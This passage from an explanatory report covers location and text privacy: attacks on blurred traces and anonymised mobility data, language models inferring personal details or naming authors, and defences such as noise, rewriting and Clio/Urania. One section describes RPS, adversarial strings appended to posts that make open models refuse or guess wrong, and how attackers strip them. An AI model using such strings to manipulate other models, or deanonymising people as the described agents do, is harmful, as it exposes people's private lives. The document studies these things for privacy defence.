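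An attacker's average error may not reveal that a sensitive visit has been exposed. In a simulation in *Ensuring Privacy in Location-Based Services* (2020), the attacker's expected error stayed close to its starting value while the attacker became increasingly certain that the user was at one secret place. *Prolonging the Hide-and-Seek Game* (2014) suggests a more pessimistic score, the smallest error over all the places where the user might be. It also lets users set the distances between places themselves, so that a slightly wrong guess can count differently when the user is at a clinic than at a supermarket.

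### What the attacker could have guessed anyway

*The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* points out that scores like Shokri's compare the attacker's answer with the truth, but do not compare the attack before and after protection. They also do not show how much the attacker knew before seeing any data.

Without the released traces, a colleague who guesses that the teacher is at school at 10:00 on a weekday will be right perhaps 95% of the time. If an attack on the traces is right 96% of the time, the release has revealed almost nothing more about her mornings. If the release raises the colleague's chance of guessing her Tuesday clinic visit from 2% to 60%, it has done serious harm, even though 60% is a lower success rate than 96%.

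The comparison needs two baselines, because the colleague could also learn about the teacher from other people's traces. Suppose the chance of guessing the clinic is 2% with no release, 5% with a release that leaves out the teacher's trace, and 60% with the full release. The rise from 2% to 5% comes from general patterns, like the employer's inference from the study of Friday visitors. The rise from 5% to 60% comes from her own record, and the city could have prevented it by leaving her trace out.

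The baseline should also be the best guess available. A weak one makes any attack look impressive.

### Guessing the type of place from blurred check-ins

Wiedemann, Kounadi and colleagues (2023) followed most of these steps in *Where You Go Is Who You Are*. They used Foursquare check-ins from 2012 and 2013 by 1,083 people in New York and 2,293 in Tokyo. The secret was the type of place a person visited, in 12 categories such as dining, nightlife and spiritual centres. They left out homes and workplaces, which an attacker can find with simple rules.

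The researchers moved each place to a random point within a chosen radius. They then trained XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, on 90% of the users and used it to predict the place categories for the rest. Its inputs included the times of the visits and the Foursquare places near the random point. The researchers turned the predictions into a profile of each person, for example 60% dining, 30% shopping and 10% nightlife, and searched for the most similar profiles among everyone's true ones. The table gives averages for the two cities at a radius of 100 metres.

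| What the attacker used | Right category | Right person among the five closest profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 15.9% | 0.3% |
| Times only | 34.4% | 2.3% |
| Category of the nearest place on the map | 45.9% | 18.3% |
| Classifier with positions only | 58.0% | 32.8% |
| Classifier with positions and times | 61.6% | 40.4% |

Blurring the position doesn't change the times, which alone gave the right category for 29.7% of places in New York and 39.1% in Tokyo. The times may have added much less than the comparison with random guessing suggests. The random guesser, which scored 15.9%, picked categories in proportion to how common they were. Always naming the most common category would do at least as well and, given that 15.9%, could score up to about 35%.

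The attacker's advantage from knowing the position shrank quickly as the radius grew. Wiedemann and colleagues measured this advantage by turning the similarity between profiles into a probability that the attacker picks the right person, then dividing that by the chance that a random pick is right.

| Radius | Median gain over a random pick |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 11 times |
| 200 m | 3.74 times |
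| 400 m | 2.13 times |

In a pool the size of New York's, a gain of 11 means a 1% chance of picking the right person. But at 100 metres, about a fifth of people had a gain of 250 or more, which means at least a 23% chance in the same pool. A city that looked only at the median gain would miss the higher risk to these people.

Wiedemann and colleagues found that at 200 metres, the right person in New York was still among the five closest profiles 23% of the time. This makes it hard to accept their suggestion that the risk becomes negligible at around that distance. They report a rate above 10% even at 1.2 km, though the curve they fitted levels off at about 6%. Their text gives the rate for random guessing as 0.6%, but five guesses among 1,083 or 2,293 people work out at about 0.3%, as in their table.

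They also tried a radius that adapted to its surroundings, always large enough to contain 16 mapped places. With the same average of 200 metres, it protected people slightly less than a fixed radius. The classifier got 52% of New York's categories right instead of 49%, and the right person was among the five closest profiles 27% of the time instead of 23%. The weaker blurring in busy districts lost more privacy than the stronger blurring elsewhere gained. But the adaptive radius removed the link between how built-up an area was and how easily the classifier could infer categories there. A publisher who cares most about the least protected people might accept slightly weaker protection on average.

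Some features of the test favour the attacker. It provides a pool of true profiles, which most attackers don't have. Every check-in is also at a place on the map, and the attacker's map has exactly the same coordinates. When the researchers replaced that map with OpenStreetMap, the 61.6% fell to 50.3% and the 40.4% to 16.0%. On GPS traces from a Swiss travel study, with only five categories of activity, the right person was among the five closest profiles 6.5% of the time, against 1.0% for random guessing.

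The classifier, however, predates current AI models. Its inputs were only counts, distances and times. They did not include opening hours, which Wiedemann and colleagues mention as a way to strengthen the attack, and the classifier could not search the web as the agents in the Swiss re-identification study did. A publisher should therefore not copy the 200-metre figure from 2023. The code and the check-ins are public, so repeating the test with a current model would be fairly easy.

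### Recovering the city and dates of a Japanese dataset

Researchers have also attacked a dataset that was already public. YJMob100K, published in 2024, contains 75 days of movements by 100,000 people in Japan. Its publishers replaced coordinates with the cells of a 200-by-200 grid and dates with day numbers, and withheld the city and year. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) recovered both the city and the year.

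They compared the density of records across the grid with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, allowing for flips and rotations. Nagoya matched almost perfectly, which confirmed an earlier study's finding about the region. To work out the dates, they used the daily rhythm of activity to separate working days from days off. Five weekdays looked like days off. Between 2015 and 2024, only one starting date, 15 September 2019, put all five on Japanese public holidays. With that starting date, the quietest day in residential areas was the day Typhoon Hagibis struck.

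The dates are convincing, but the claim to have aligned the map to within metres is less so. The coordinates printed for a Nagoya exhibition hall are roughly 50 km east of it, though this may be a misprint. Either way, people's positions are only as precise as the grid.

Mishra and colleagues then counted how many people an outsider could single out.

| What the outsider knows | People singled out |
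|---|---|
| One place and half-hour | 13% |
| Two places and half-hours | 97% |
| Home and work cells | 68% |
| Home, work and one other regular place | 91% |
| Home, work and two other regular places | more than 98% |

The traces were just as distinctive before anyone recovered the city and the dates, but an outsider could not easily have matched them to people. Someone who had seen a person at a Nagoya hospital on 12 November 2019 would not have known which cell and day number to look up. Mishra and colleagues named nobody, and reported the problem to the dataset's publishers and Japan's privacy regulator. Their figures therefore measure how many people are open to matching, and nobody knows how many an attacker could name.

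They also looked at cells containing places such as hospitals, temples, nightclubs and party offices. For more than half of the people recorded in such cells, the three they visited most were enough to single them out. A whole cell counts as sensitive if it contains one such place, so many of these people may only have been nearby.

Mishra and colleagues also tried better protection, adding geo-indistinguishable noise with a radius of 1 km, but Nagoya was still the best match. This is unsurprising, since moving points by a kilometre or so hardly changes the outline of a whole metropolitan area. The noise increased the error in finding people's homes, but only to a limited extent.

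They next tried randomised response, in which the phone reports either its true cell or a random other one. With k possible cells, it reports the true one with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).

If all 40,000 cells are possible and ε = 6, the chance of reporting the true cell is only 1%. But each wrong cell is about 400 times less likely to be reported than the true one. Among 500 reports from home, about five will name the right cell, and no other cell is likely to appear more than twice. Planar Laplace noise has the same weakness to repeated reports. In the tests, the attacker's success in finding home and work climbed back towards its original level once ε reached about 6. At ε = 2 or less, it fell substantially, but the noise badly distorted the counts of people in each cell.

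Mishra and colleagues conclude that current techniques cannot protect large mobility datasets, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They tested only noise added to one position at a time and an extreme method that scrambled the map. They did not test published counts or synthetic traces, and they left out PrivTrace because it would be too slow on data this large.

### Leaks in fitness and dating apps

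Apps can leak a location through numbers shown beside the map. Fitness apps such as Strava let users hide the part of a run that lies within a set distance of home. In 2022, Karel Dhondt and colleagues at KU Leuven tested these hidden zones on 1.4 million Strava activities and found the protected place in up to 85% of them. The map left out the start of the run, but the published distance still included it, and the street network limited where a run of that length could have begun. Larger zones gave better protection. An app can also leave the hidden stretch out of the published distance, although it then shows a shorter distance than the user ran.

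Dating apps have had a similar problem with the distance they show between two users. A KU Leuven team that again included Dhondt examined 15 of these apps in 2024 and found that six allowed one user to pinpoint another. Someone who checks the distance from several places can work out the one spot that fits them all. Rounding the displayed distance doesn't prevent this, because the point at which the rounded number changes still depends on the exact position. A safer design coarsens the position first and calculates every distance and search result from the coarse version, so even repeated queries reveal only the coarse area.

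Neither problem would have shown up in a test of the map alone. A test should give the attacker everything the product shows or returns, including totals, filters and search results.

### When European law treats a trace as anonymous

An attack test can also help determine whether data is anonymous and therefore outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify them.

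The Court of Justice of the European Union explained how to apply this test in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte. The case fell under a separate law for EU institutions, but the court described that law's definition of personal data as essentially identical to the GDPR's, according to the copy of the judgment on Lexploria.

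The Court rejected the supervisor's argument that coded data is always personal data for everyone. The data remained personal for the SRB, which could connect the codes to names. It might not be personal for Deloitte if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify people in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other information. A means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, because the law forbids it or it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work.

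If the teacher's city sends coded traces to a university, they are still personal data for the city, which keeps the original file. Whether they are personal data for the university depends on the second condition, and traces are much easier to cross-check than most data because they show where people live and work. The city must also tell residents about the university when it collects the data, even if the university could never identify anyone, because the Court held that this duty depends on the position of whoever collects the data.

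Publishing the traces online would be harder to defend. The Court noted that impersonal data can become personal when its holder makes it available to others who have means reasonably likely to identify people. It is then personal data for them and, indirectly, for the holder. A legal ban on identification may restrain a university, but anyone can download a public file, including people who would ignore the ban.

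The agents in the Swiss study found names for a few dollars each, which weakens the argument that identifying people takes disproportionate effort. But those traces were unprotected, and the Court was not ruling on location data or AI agents, so the figures do not settle the legal status of a coarsened or noisy file. The city would have to run the same kind of attack on the file it plans to release, and record how many people the agents name correctly and at what cost.

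The answer can also change after publication. Mondaq's *The art of staying anonymous confirmed European court decides* lists cost, time, the technology available when the data is processed, and technological developments among the factors to consider. A city that shares traces under contract can repeat the test when better models appear and stop sharing if the attack succeeds. It cannot recall a file people have already downloaded, so it should leave a wide margin for attacks that do not work yet before publishing one.

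## Add noise to text or rewrite it before a model reads it

The schoolteacher may reveal her clinic visits in writing even if a data holder hides them in her location trace. Suppose she posts this under a pseudonym: "After school, four hours on the machine, then I walk to prayers." The post names no illness, religion or place, but a reader who knows how long dialysis takes can guess that she is a dialysis patient, works or studies at a school, and is religious.

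### What language models infer from posts

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, made the first broad measurement of how well language models infer personal details from text. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and read them to label each commenter's age, sex, location, income and four other attributes. They then gave the comments to nine models. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time. In one example, a commuter complained about getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time. Commercial tools that strip out names and places did not prevent these inferences, because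 slang and context remained.

The 85% figure doesn't apply to a typical Reddit user, because Staab and colleagues took comments from 381 forums where people were likely to mention personal details, and chose which labels to test by how certain the human reader was. They also scored answers against the readers' conclusions, without checking those conclusions with the users.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could go further and name the author. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed names, links and usernames, and gave agents with web search a summary of what was left. The agents named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, about as much as running an agent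 on a location trace in the Swiss study.

In a second test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Language models summarised each person's posts, a similarity search produced a shortlist, and stronger models picked the best match or rejected them all. When the threshold was set so that 99% of the matches were correct, this method found 45.1% of the matching accounts. A method adapted from the original attack on Netflix ratings found 0.1%.

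Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link a forum account to their CV are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. A smaller test avoids this problem by using interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agents named 9 of the 33 scientists the researchers tried to identify, but the researchers had to judge for themselves whether those matches were right.

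Each extra detail in text can make its writer easier to identify, just as each extra point in a location trace can. Lermen and colleagues split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets and tried to match each user across them. With 90% of matches correct, they found 3.1% of the users who mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

Research on defences has mostly addressed problems other than inference. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. Less than 8% dealt with inferring people's attributes, collecting scattered facts about them or leaking data through AI agents.

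### From map distance to word distance

The most direct way to apply location methods to text is to add noise to words. Many language programs represent a word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers learned from how people use the word. Words with similar uses have vectors that are close together, so "press" is nearer to "media" than to "cooking". Geo-indistinguishability requires only a distance between possible inputs, so it can use the distance between word vectors. If d(w, w′) is the distance between the vectors of two words, metric differential privacy limits the probabilities that they produce any given output to differing by a factor of at most e^(ε·d(w, w′)), as with two places on a map. Without the distance, every word would need a similar chance of becoming any given word in the dictionary, and the output would be meaningless.

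*Generalised Differential Privacy for Text Document Processing* (Fernandes, Dras and McIver, 2018) takes the noise that Andrés and colleagues designed for maps and extends it to vectors of any length. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar method, developed at Amazon, that treats each word separately.

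1. It looks up the word's vector.
2. It draws a random direction and a random distance, and moves the vector by that much. For a vector of n numbers, the average distance is n/ε. On a map n is 2, which gives the average displacement of 2/ε for planar Laplace noise.
3. It finds the word whose vector is nearest to the new point and outputs that word.

In examples from Feyisetan and colleagues, noise that left words unchanged about 5% of the time turned "hockey" into "futsal" or "broomball". With less noise, which left words unchanged about 30% of the time, "hockey" became "nhl" or "hockeyroos", the name of Australia's women's field hockey team, or stayed the same.

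### The guarantee for a 12-word sentence

The teacher's post has 12 words. Suppose an observer sees the noisy version and wonders whether the original was her post or this harmless one of the same length: "After work, two hours at the gym, then I drive to dinner." Six words differ. The program draws separate noise for each word, so the exponents add up to

ε · [d(school, work) + d(four, two) + d(on, at) + d(machine, gym) + d(walk, drive) + d(prayers, dinner)].

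Fernandes and colleagues report an average distance of 2.816 for four pairs of related words, such as "press" and "media". If the six pairs here are about as far apart, their distances add up to 16.9. The researchers tested values of ε from 10 to 30, and also report that text was unrecognisable at ε = 1 and did not change at ε = 40. The table gives the factor that the guarantee permits at each of these settings.

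| ε | One word differs | Six words differ | All 12 words differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (text unrecognisable) | 17 | 22 million | about 10^15 |
| 10 | 1.7 trillion | about 10^73 | about 10^147 |
| 30 | about 10^37 | about 10^220 | about 10^440 |
| 40 (text unchanged) | about 10^49 | about 10^293 | about 10^587 |

The guarantee rules out almost nothing, even for one word, at any setting that leaves the text usable. Limiting the factor for these two sentences to 2 would require an ε of about 0.04. The noise would then move each 300-number vector by about 7,300 on average, whereas related words are less than 3 apart.

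The real exposure is smaller than these limits suggest. The typical case was close to the worst case for noise on a single map position, but not in 300 dimensions, where very little of the noise points towards or away from any particular alternative word. At ε = 10, a typical noisy vector makes the true word look only about 4 times as likely as an alternative 2.816 away, compared with 1.7 trillion times in the worst case. Over six words, the typical factor grows to nearly 3,000, which would still make the observer almost certain which sentence was the original. At ε = 30, it is over 100,000 for a single word. Replacing each noisy vector with the nearest word discards some of this evidence.

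Feyisetan and colleagues write that their paper "makes no claim to provide privacy guarantees in the traditional sense". Its formal protection is meant for people who each submit one word, such as a survey answer. They recommend choosing ε by running the program and seeing how it changes words. With vectors of 50 numbers and ε = 5, every word produced at least 300 different replacements in 1,000 runs and no word stayed the same more than 500 times, which is reasonable protection for a one-word answer.

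The privacy guarantee weakens when people apply the method to whole documents, because the budgets for individual words add up. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, explain that a budget of 3 per word becomes 3n for a document of n words, or 600 for a 200-word post. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, point out that the metric version of the definition hides this growth. Longer texts are further apart under the usual distance, so the output probabilities may differ by a larger factor while the quoted ε stays the same.

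The guarantee also doesn't hold, at any finite ε, between texts of different lengths. The program replaces each word with exactly one other, so an 11-word post can never produce a 12-word output. *1-Diffractor* (2024), which describes a faster method of the same kind, acknowledges that the output reveals the number of words in a sentence.

### Why a nearby word can reveal the same secret

Moving a map point from the dialysis clinic to a street 500 metres away can make the visit look like a shopping trip, but moving the word "dialysis" a short distance might produce "kidney" or "transplant", which would still reveal an illness. Words used in similar ways have vectors that are close together, and such words often reveal similar things. At a noise level where about 20% of words were left unchanged, Feyisetan and colleagues' replacements for "hockey" included "goaltender", "defenceman" and "ohl"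 (a Canadian junior hockey league), which make the original subject easy to guess.

For some purposes this is an advantage. Fernandes and colleagues wanted to hide who wrote a text while keeping its topic, and tested this on fan fiction about Harry Potter and *Twilight*. Among 50 authors, a standard program named the right one for 27 texts before the noise was added and for 10 afterwards, at ε = 10. Another program identified the topic of 43 texts both before and after. That is a good result for hiding an author's name, but not for hiding that the author has kidney disease, because then the topic itself has to be hidden.

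Some of the most revealing words may not change. Fernandes and colleagues' program had no vectors for names such as Severus Snape, so it left them in the text, and they suspect that this helped the attacker identify authors who had a favourite character. The name of a small clinic or a street could survive in the same way. A word that has a vector can also survive if it has few close neighbours, because the nearest word to the noisy point can still be the original. Uniform noise on a map has the same weakness in the countryside, where places are far apart. *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* (2020) warns that leaving a sensitive word unchanged could cause a severe breach, and changes the shape of the noise to make this less likely.

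The clues in the teacher's post are also spread over several words. Neither "machine" nor "four hours" reveals anything by itself, but together they suggest dialysis, and her other posts might mention a low-potassium diet or a holiday she can't take. A program that handles one word at a time can't recognise such a combination, and it applies as much noise to "the" as to "machine". A reader can also use the unchanged words to work out the ones that were replaced. If the output is "After school, four hours on the appliance, then I walk to prayer", most people could restore the original.

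### Attacks on noisy text

Mattern and colleagues tested the Amazon method on 10,000 film reviews by ten prolific reviewers. They trained a classifier based on BERT, an early language model, to identify the author of each review. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guessing. They also trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, to see how much of the content survived.

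| Text | Author, attacker trained on original reviews | Author, attacker trained on noisy reviews | Positive or negative, trained on noisy reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Noise at ε = 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Noise at ε = 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

The first column overstates how well the noise protects reviewers, because the attacker had never seen noisy text. An attacker who knows the method can run it on other reviews and train on the result, and at ε = 10 this restored most of the accuracy. At ε = 6 the attacker did much worse, but predictions of whether the reviewer liked the film also got much worse. These values of ε are not comparable with those of Fernandes and colleagues, because Mattern and colleagues used vectors of 50 numbers.

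Part of the problem is that the noise doesn't change sentence structure. If a reviewer writes long sentences full of subordinate clauses, the altered text will have them too, and Mattern and colleagues cite earlier work that identified authors from sentence structure alone. The noise also damages the grammar. At ε = 10, it replaced 7.8% of words, or about one in 13, with words of a different part of speech, such as a noun with an adjective.

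Tong and colleagues showed that language models could use context to reverse some of the replacements. Meisenbacher and colleagues later asked newer, large language models to reconstruct original texts from noisy versions. They tested four noise methods on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, posts from a mental health forum and emails from the energy company Enron. The models recovered some of the original meaning and sometimes made the writers easier to identify.

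In other settings, however, the reconstructed text protected authors better than the noisy text, and it was always much more coherent. Protection probably improved because a language model fills gaps with ordinary phrasing, which removes some of the author's own habits. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that whoever adds the noise should also reconstruct the text and release only the result. As with remapping a noisy position, this leaves the formal guarantee unchanged, because the model's only input is the noisy text.

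Reconstructing the original text doesn't violate the guarantee either. No processing of the noisy text can exceed the permitted factor, but that factor is so large that a language model can recover nearly all of the original without reaching it.

### Paraphrasing with a privacy budget

A paraphrase can change the length and structure of a sentence as well as its words. Mattern and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on pairs of sentences in which one implied the other, so that it learned to restate what it was given. GPT-2 writes one word at a time. It gives each possible next word a score u and picks a word with a probability proportional to

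e^(u/T).

T is the temperature, and a higher T makes the choice more random. Sampling words this way has the same form as the exponential mechanism, the standard private method for choosing from a list. If every score lies between 0 and 1, each word uses at most 2/T of the privacy budget, and a paraphrase of n words uses at most 2n/T. The budget used still grows with the length of the paraphrase, but the paraphrase no longer has to have the same number of words as the original.

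On the film reviews, an attacker trained on paraphrases scored between 0.62 and 0.66 at identifying the author, close to the 0.58 for word noise at ε = 6. But the paraphrases kept much more of the content. The score for telling positive reviews from negative ones was 0.40 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for word noise. On Yelp reviews, paraphrasing lowered the attacker's score from 0.80 to between 0.35 and 0.39. Paraphrasing is the better method, but an attacker can still identify authors far more often than by guessing.

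It is hard to see how the tested system could have had the guarantee, though. At the strictest setting, T was 20, so with scores between 0 and 1, no word could be more than e^(1/20), or about 1.05, times as likely as any other. GPT-2 would then choose almost evenly from about 50,000 words and word fragments, which should produce gibberish. Yet its output scored about as well as the original reviews on a standard measure of fluency, so something else must have narrowed the choice. If the program first shortlisted likely words based on the text, that would break the guarantee, as it did for the trace generators that built their lists of options from real traces.

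The measurements suggest that the rewriting protected people more than the randomness did. Between the strictest and loosest settings, ε increased 200-fold, but the attacker's score rose only from 0.62 to 0.66. A version that kept word scores within the limit would need a very large privacy budget to produce sensible text. For the best word to have even a 50% chance against 50,000 others with a score of 0, 1/T has to be about 10.8. That uses a budget of 21.6 per word, or about 260 for a 12-word post.

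According to *Inspecting the Representation Manifold of Differentially-Private Text* (2025), a paraphrasing model's success depends on how closely its training text resembles the text that needs protection.

### Rewriting until a model guesses wrong

Another approach, adversarial anonymisation, gives up the formal guarantee and uses a language model as a test attacker. Staab and colleagues proposed it in a later paper, *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*. One model reads the text, guesses the protected attributes and explains its guesses. A second model, or the same one in another role, rewrites the text to remove the clues. These steps repeat until the guesses become too uncertain, the text stops changing or a set number of rounds has passed.

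The teacher's post might become "After work I have a long appointment, and then I meet some people." The rewrite removes the school, the machine and the prayers because the test attacker would have cited them as evidence. Noise added word by word isn't guided by which words an attacker would use.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, compared this method with their own version, TRACE, which gives the rewriting model two more pieces of information. The first is a list of the words that received the most attention in a small open model as it was about to guess the attribute. The second is a step-by-step account of the attacker's reasoning, with the phrase that supports each step. Both methods stopped after at most five rounds. The table shows how often GPT-4o guessed the right attribute when it had also rewritten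 the text.

| Text | Unprotected | Adversarial anonymisation | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 71% | 26% | 27% |
| Synthetic profiles with many comments | 71% | 42% | 34% |
| Real Reddit comments | 79% | 41% | 30% |

Rewriting helped much more than masking. In an earlier test, GPT-4 as the attacker still had 56% accuracy on the synthetic comments after Microsoft's Azure service had blanked out names, places and similar details. TRACE's advantage over the older method is less certain. TRACE did slightly worse on the synthetic comments in this comparison. The percentages for the real comments are all multiples of one seventieth, so there were probably only about 70 answers to guess, and the gap between 41% and 30% would be eight answers.

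How well rewriting works depends on the attribute. Yan and colleagues give separate figures for TRACE against Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

| Attribute | Unprotected | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Education | 16% | 15% |

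Guesses about where someone lives or works usually depend on a few specific clues that a model can remove. If the test had similar numbers of men and women, the 53% accuracy for gender is close to chance and the rewritten text revealed little about it, although Yan and colleagues treat this result as a weakness of rewriting. The result for income is more worrying, since accuracy fell by only ten points, to 41%.

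Rewriting also removes content the writer may want to keep. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, someone in Montreal remembers a teenage obsession with James Bond and Sean Connery, and calls himself a bloke. In the rewritten version, "a person in a city" likes "famous movies and the classics". The attacker then guessed the wrong gender, but readers could no longer tell which films the writer loved. A language model scored the rewritten texts for meaning and readability. TRACE got 87 out of 100 against the older method's 88 in one comparison, and 81 against 92 in another.

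A stronger attacker can also find clues that the rewriting model missed. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the synthetic profiles with TRACE, GPT-3.5 correctly guessed 32% of the attributes and GPT-4o 41%. The strongest attackers in the study were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer leading models. A post may stay online for years, so someone could later analyze it with a model that doesn't exist yet.

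The author also has to trust whoever runs the rewriting model. Sending a post to a commercial chatbot reveals the original to its operator, much as quadtree cloaking reveals exact positions to the server. Mireshghallah and Li found that by September 2025 the consumer services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all used conversations for training unless the user opted out. The author can avoid this by running an open model on their own computer, though it may rewrite less well.

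### Adding words that make a model refuse

Yan and colleagues' most striking results come from a second step called RPS, which leaves the clues in the post and adds a string of words to the end that makes a language model refuse to guess. A program finds the string by trial and error, changing a few words at a time and keeping the changes that make a refusal more likely. It needs the probabilities the model gives to each possible reply, so the researchers could use it directly only on open models.

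The combination, TRACE-RPS, reduced accuracy on open models from around 50% to below 5%, and sometimes to zero. RPS alone kept it below 7%. Those figures count every refusal as a failed guess. An attacker can still guess at random after a refusal, and when Yan and colleagues allowed for that, the success rate against TRACE-RPS was about 13% to 16%. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, answered even after starting to refuse. For these, the researchers searched for a string that would make the model give a particular wrong answer instead. Used alone, this method reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy from 58% to 10%.

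An attacker can delete the string. Yan and colleagues tested this on posts protected by RPS alone. They either cut characters off the end or asked GPT-4o to remove anything that looked out of place.

| What the attacker did | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Read the unprotected post | 54% | 57% |
| Read the post with the added string | 2% | 0% |
| Cut characters off the end | 27% | 1% |
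| Had GPT-4o clean the text first | 24% | 34% |

Yan and colleagues describe the defence as robust because the accuracy stayed well below its original level. But these countermeasures are simple, and one of them raised the accuracy from zero to 34%. If an attacker removes the string completely, only the rewriting still protects the author. The string also gives no protection against a human reader. Strings also worked on some related models, including two versions of Llama 3.2 that the program had not used in its search. This suggests they can help against an attacker who happens to use a similar model, but a determined attacker can choose a different model or try several.

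So the below-5% figure applies mostly to an attacker who uses a known model and doesn't notice the defence. The figures for rewriting alone, roughly 25% to 35% against the stronger models, are a better guide for someone posting today.

These studies don't directly compare the methods that have a privacy budget with adversarial anonymisation. Yan and colleagues included no differentially private method in their comparison. The studies led by Mattern and by Meisenbacher mainly tested whether an attacker could identify the author, not whether it could infer an illness or an income. A proper comparison would run the same attackers on the same posts, protected by each method, and measure how much of the meaning survives. On present evidence, rewriting with a test attacker is the better choice for someone about to publish a post, because it removes the clues that a model would use. Word-level noise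 is hard to recommend for anything longer than a survey answer.

None of these methods deals well with a long posting history. The agents in Lermen and colleagues' study identified people by combining jobs, interests and passing remarks, most of which nobody would call sensitive. A rewriting model told to hide the teacher's illness and religion would leave in her opinions on films, which could link her pseudonym to an account in her own name. Differential privacy at least provides a way to add up the privacy loss over several releases, though the total soon becomes too large to be useful. With adversarial anonymisation, the teacher would have to run the test attacker on all her posts together each time she added one, and delete or rewrite old posts if it succeeded.

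## Publish statistics about text, or train on it, with differential privacy

Protecting a single post by adding noise takes a very large privacy budget, because the post is the whole output. A company that holds millions of conversations can instead publish only what many of them have in common, much as a city can publish counts instead of location traces. Counts need categories, and while a city can divide its map into squares before looking at any data, nobody knows in advance what people will ask a chatbot. A category taken from the conversations could itself reveal one of them.

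### How Clio summarises conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. A language model, instructed to leave out private details, reads each conversation and writes a short description, such as what the user wanted done. A program turns the descriptions into vectors and groups similar ones into clusters. Another model, given the same privacy instruction, writes a title and summary for each cluster. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or separate accounts, and a final model removes any summary that still contains private information. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

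If the schoolteacher asks Claude which foods are low in potassium, an analyst might see a cluster called "Diet advice for kidney patients" but not her question or her account.

The minimum cluster size works like a minimum count for an area. Requiring a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations stops one heavy user from filling a cluster alone. As with area counts, readers can still work out some hidden values by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The high-frustration category is left out because it is too small, but readers can infer that it contains the one remaining conversation. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it helps to expose an identifiable person, group or organisation.

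Tamkin and colleagues considered k-anonymity and differential privacy hard to apply to free-text summaries, so they relied on testing. Their audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

Anthropic now shares some results from Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, outside the company. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), three outside research groups each received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic published those results. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters and failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies.

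### What Urania adds

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does a similar job with differential privacy. The model that writes its final summaries never receives any conversations.

1. As in Clio, a model describes each conversation and a program turns the description into a vector.
2. A private clustering method chooses the centres of the clusters, with enough noise to hide the effect of any one conversation. Each conversation then joins the nearest centre, but the program never releases these assignments.
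3. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters that fall below a threshold.
4. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a list of about 200. The program counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common ones.
5. A model writes the summary from those keywords alone, which uses no more of the budget.

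The keyword list must also come from public text or from a separate differentially private selection step. Otherwise, it could include the name of a rare disease that only one person had typed.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Clio's code is not public, so they compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio. The total ε in the table includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list. The privacy guarantee also includes a small allowance, δ.

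| ε for clusters | ε for keywords | Total ε | Largest factor | Share of simplified Clio's topics that Urania found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 148 | 8% |
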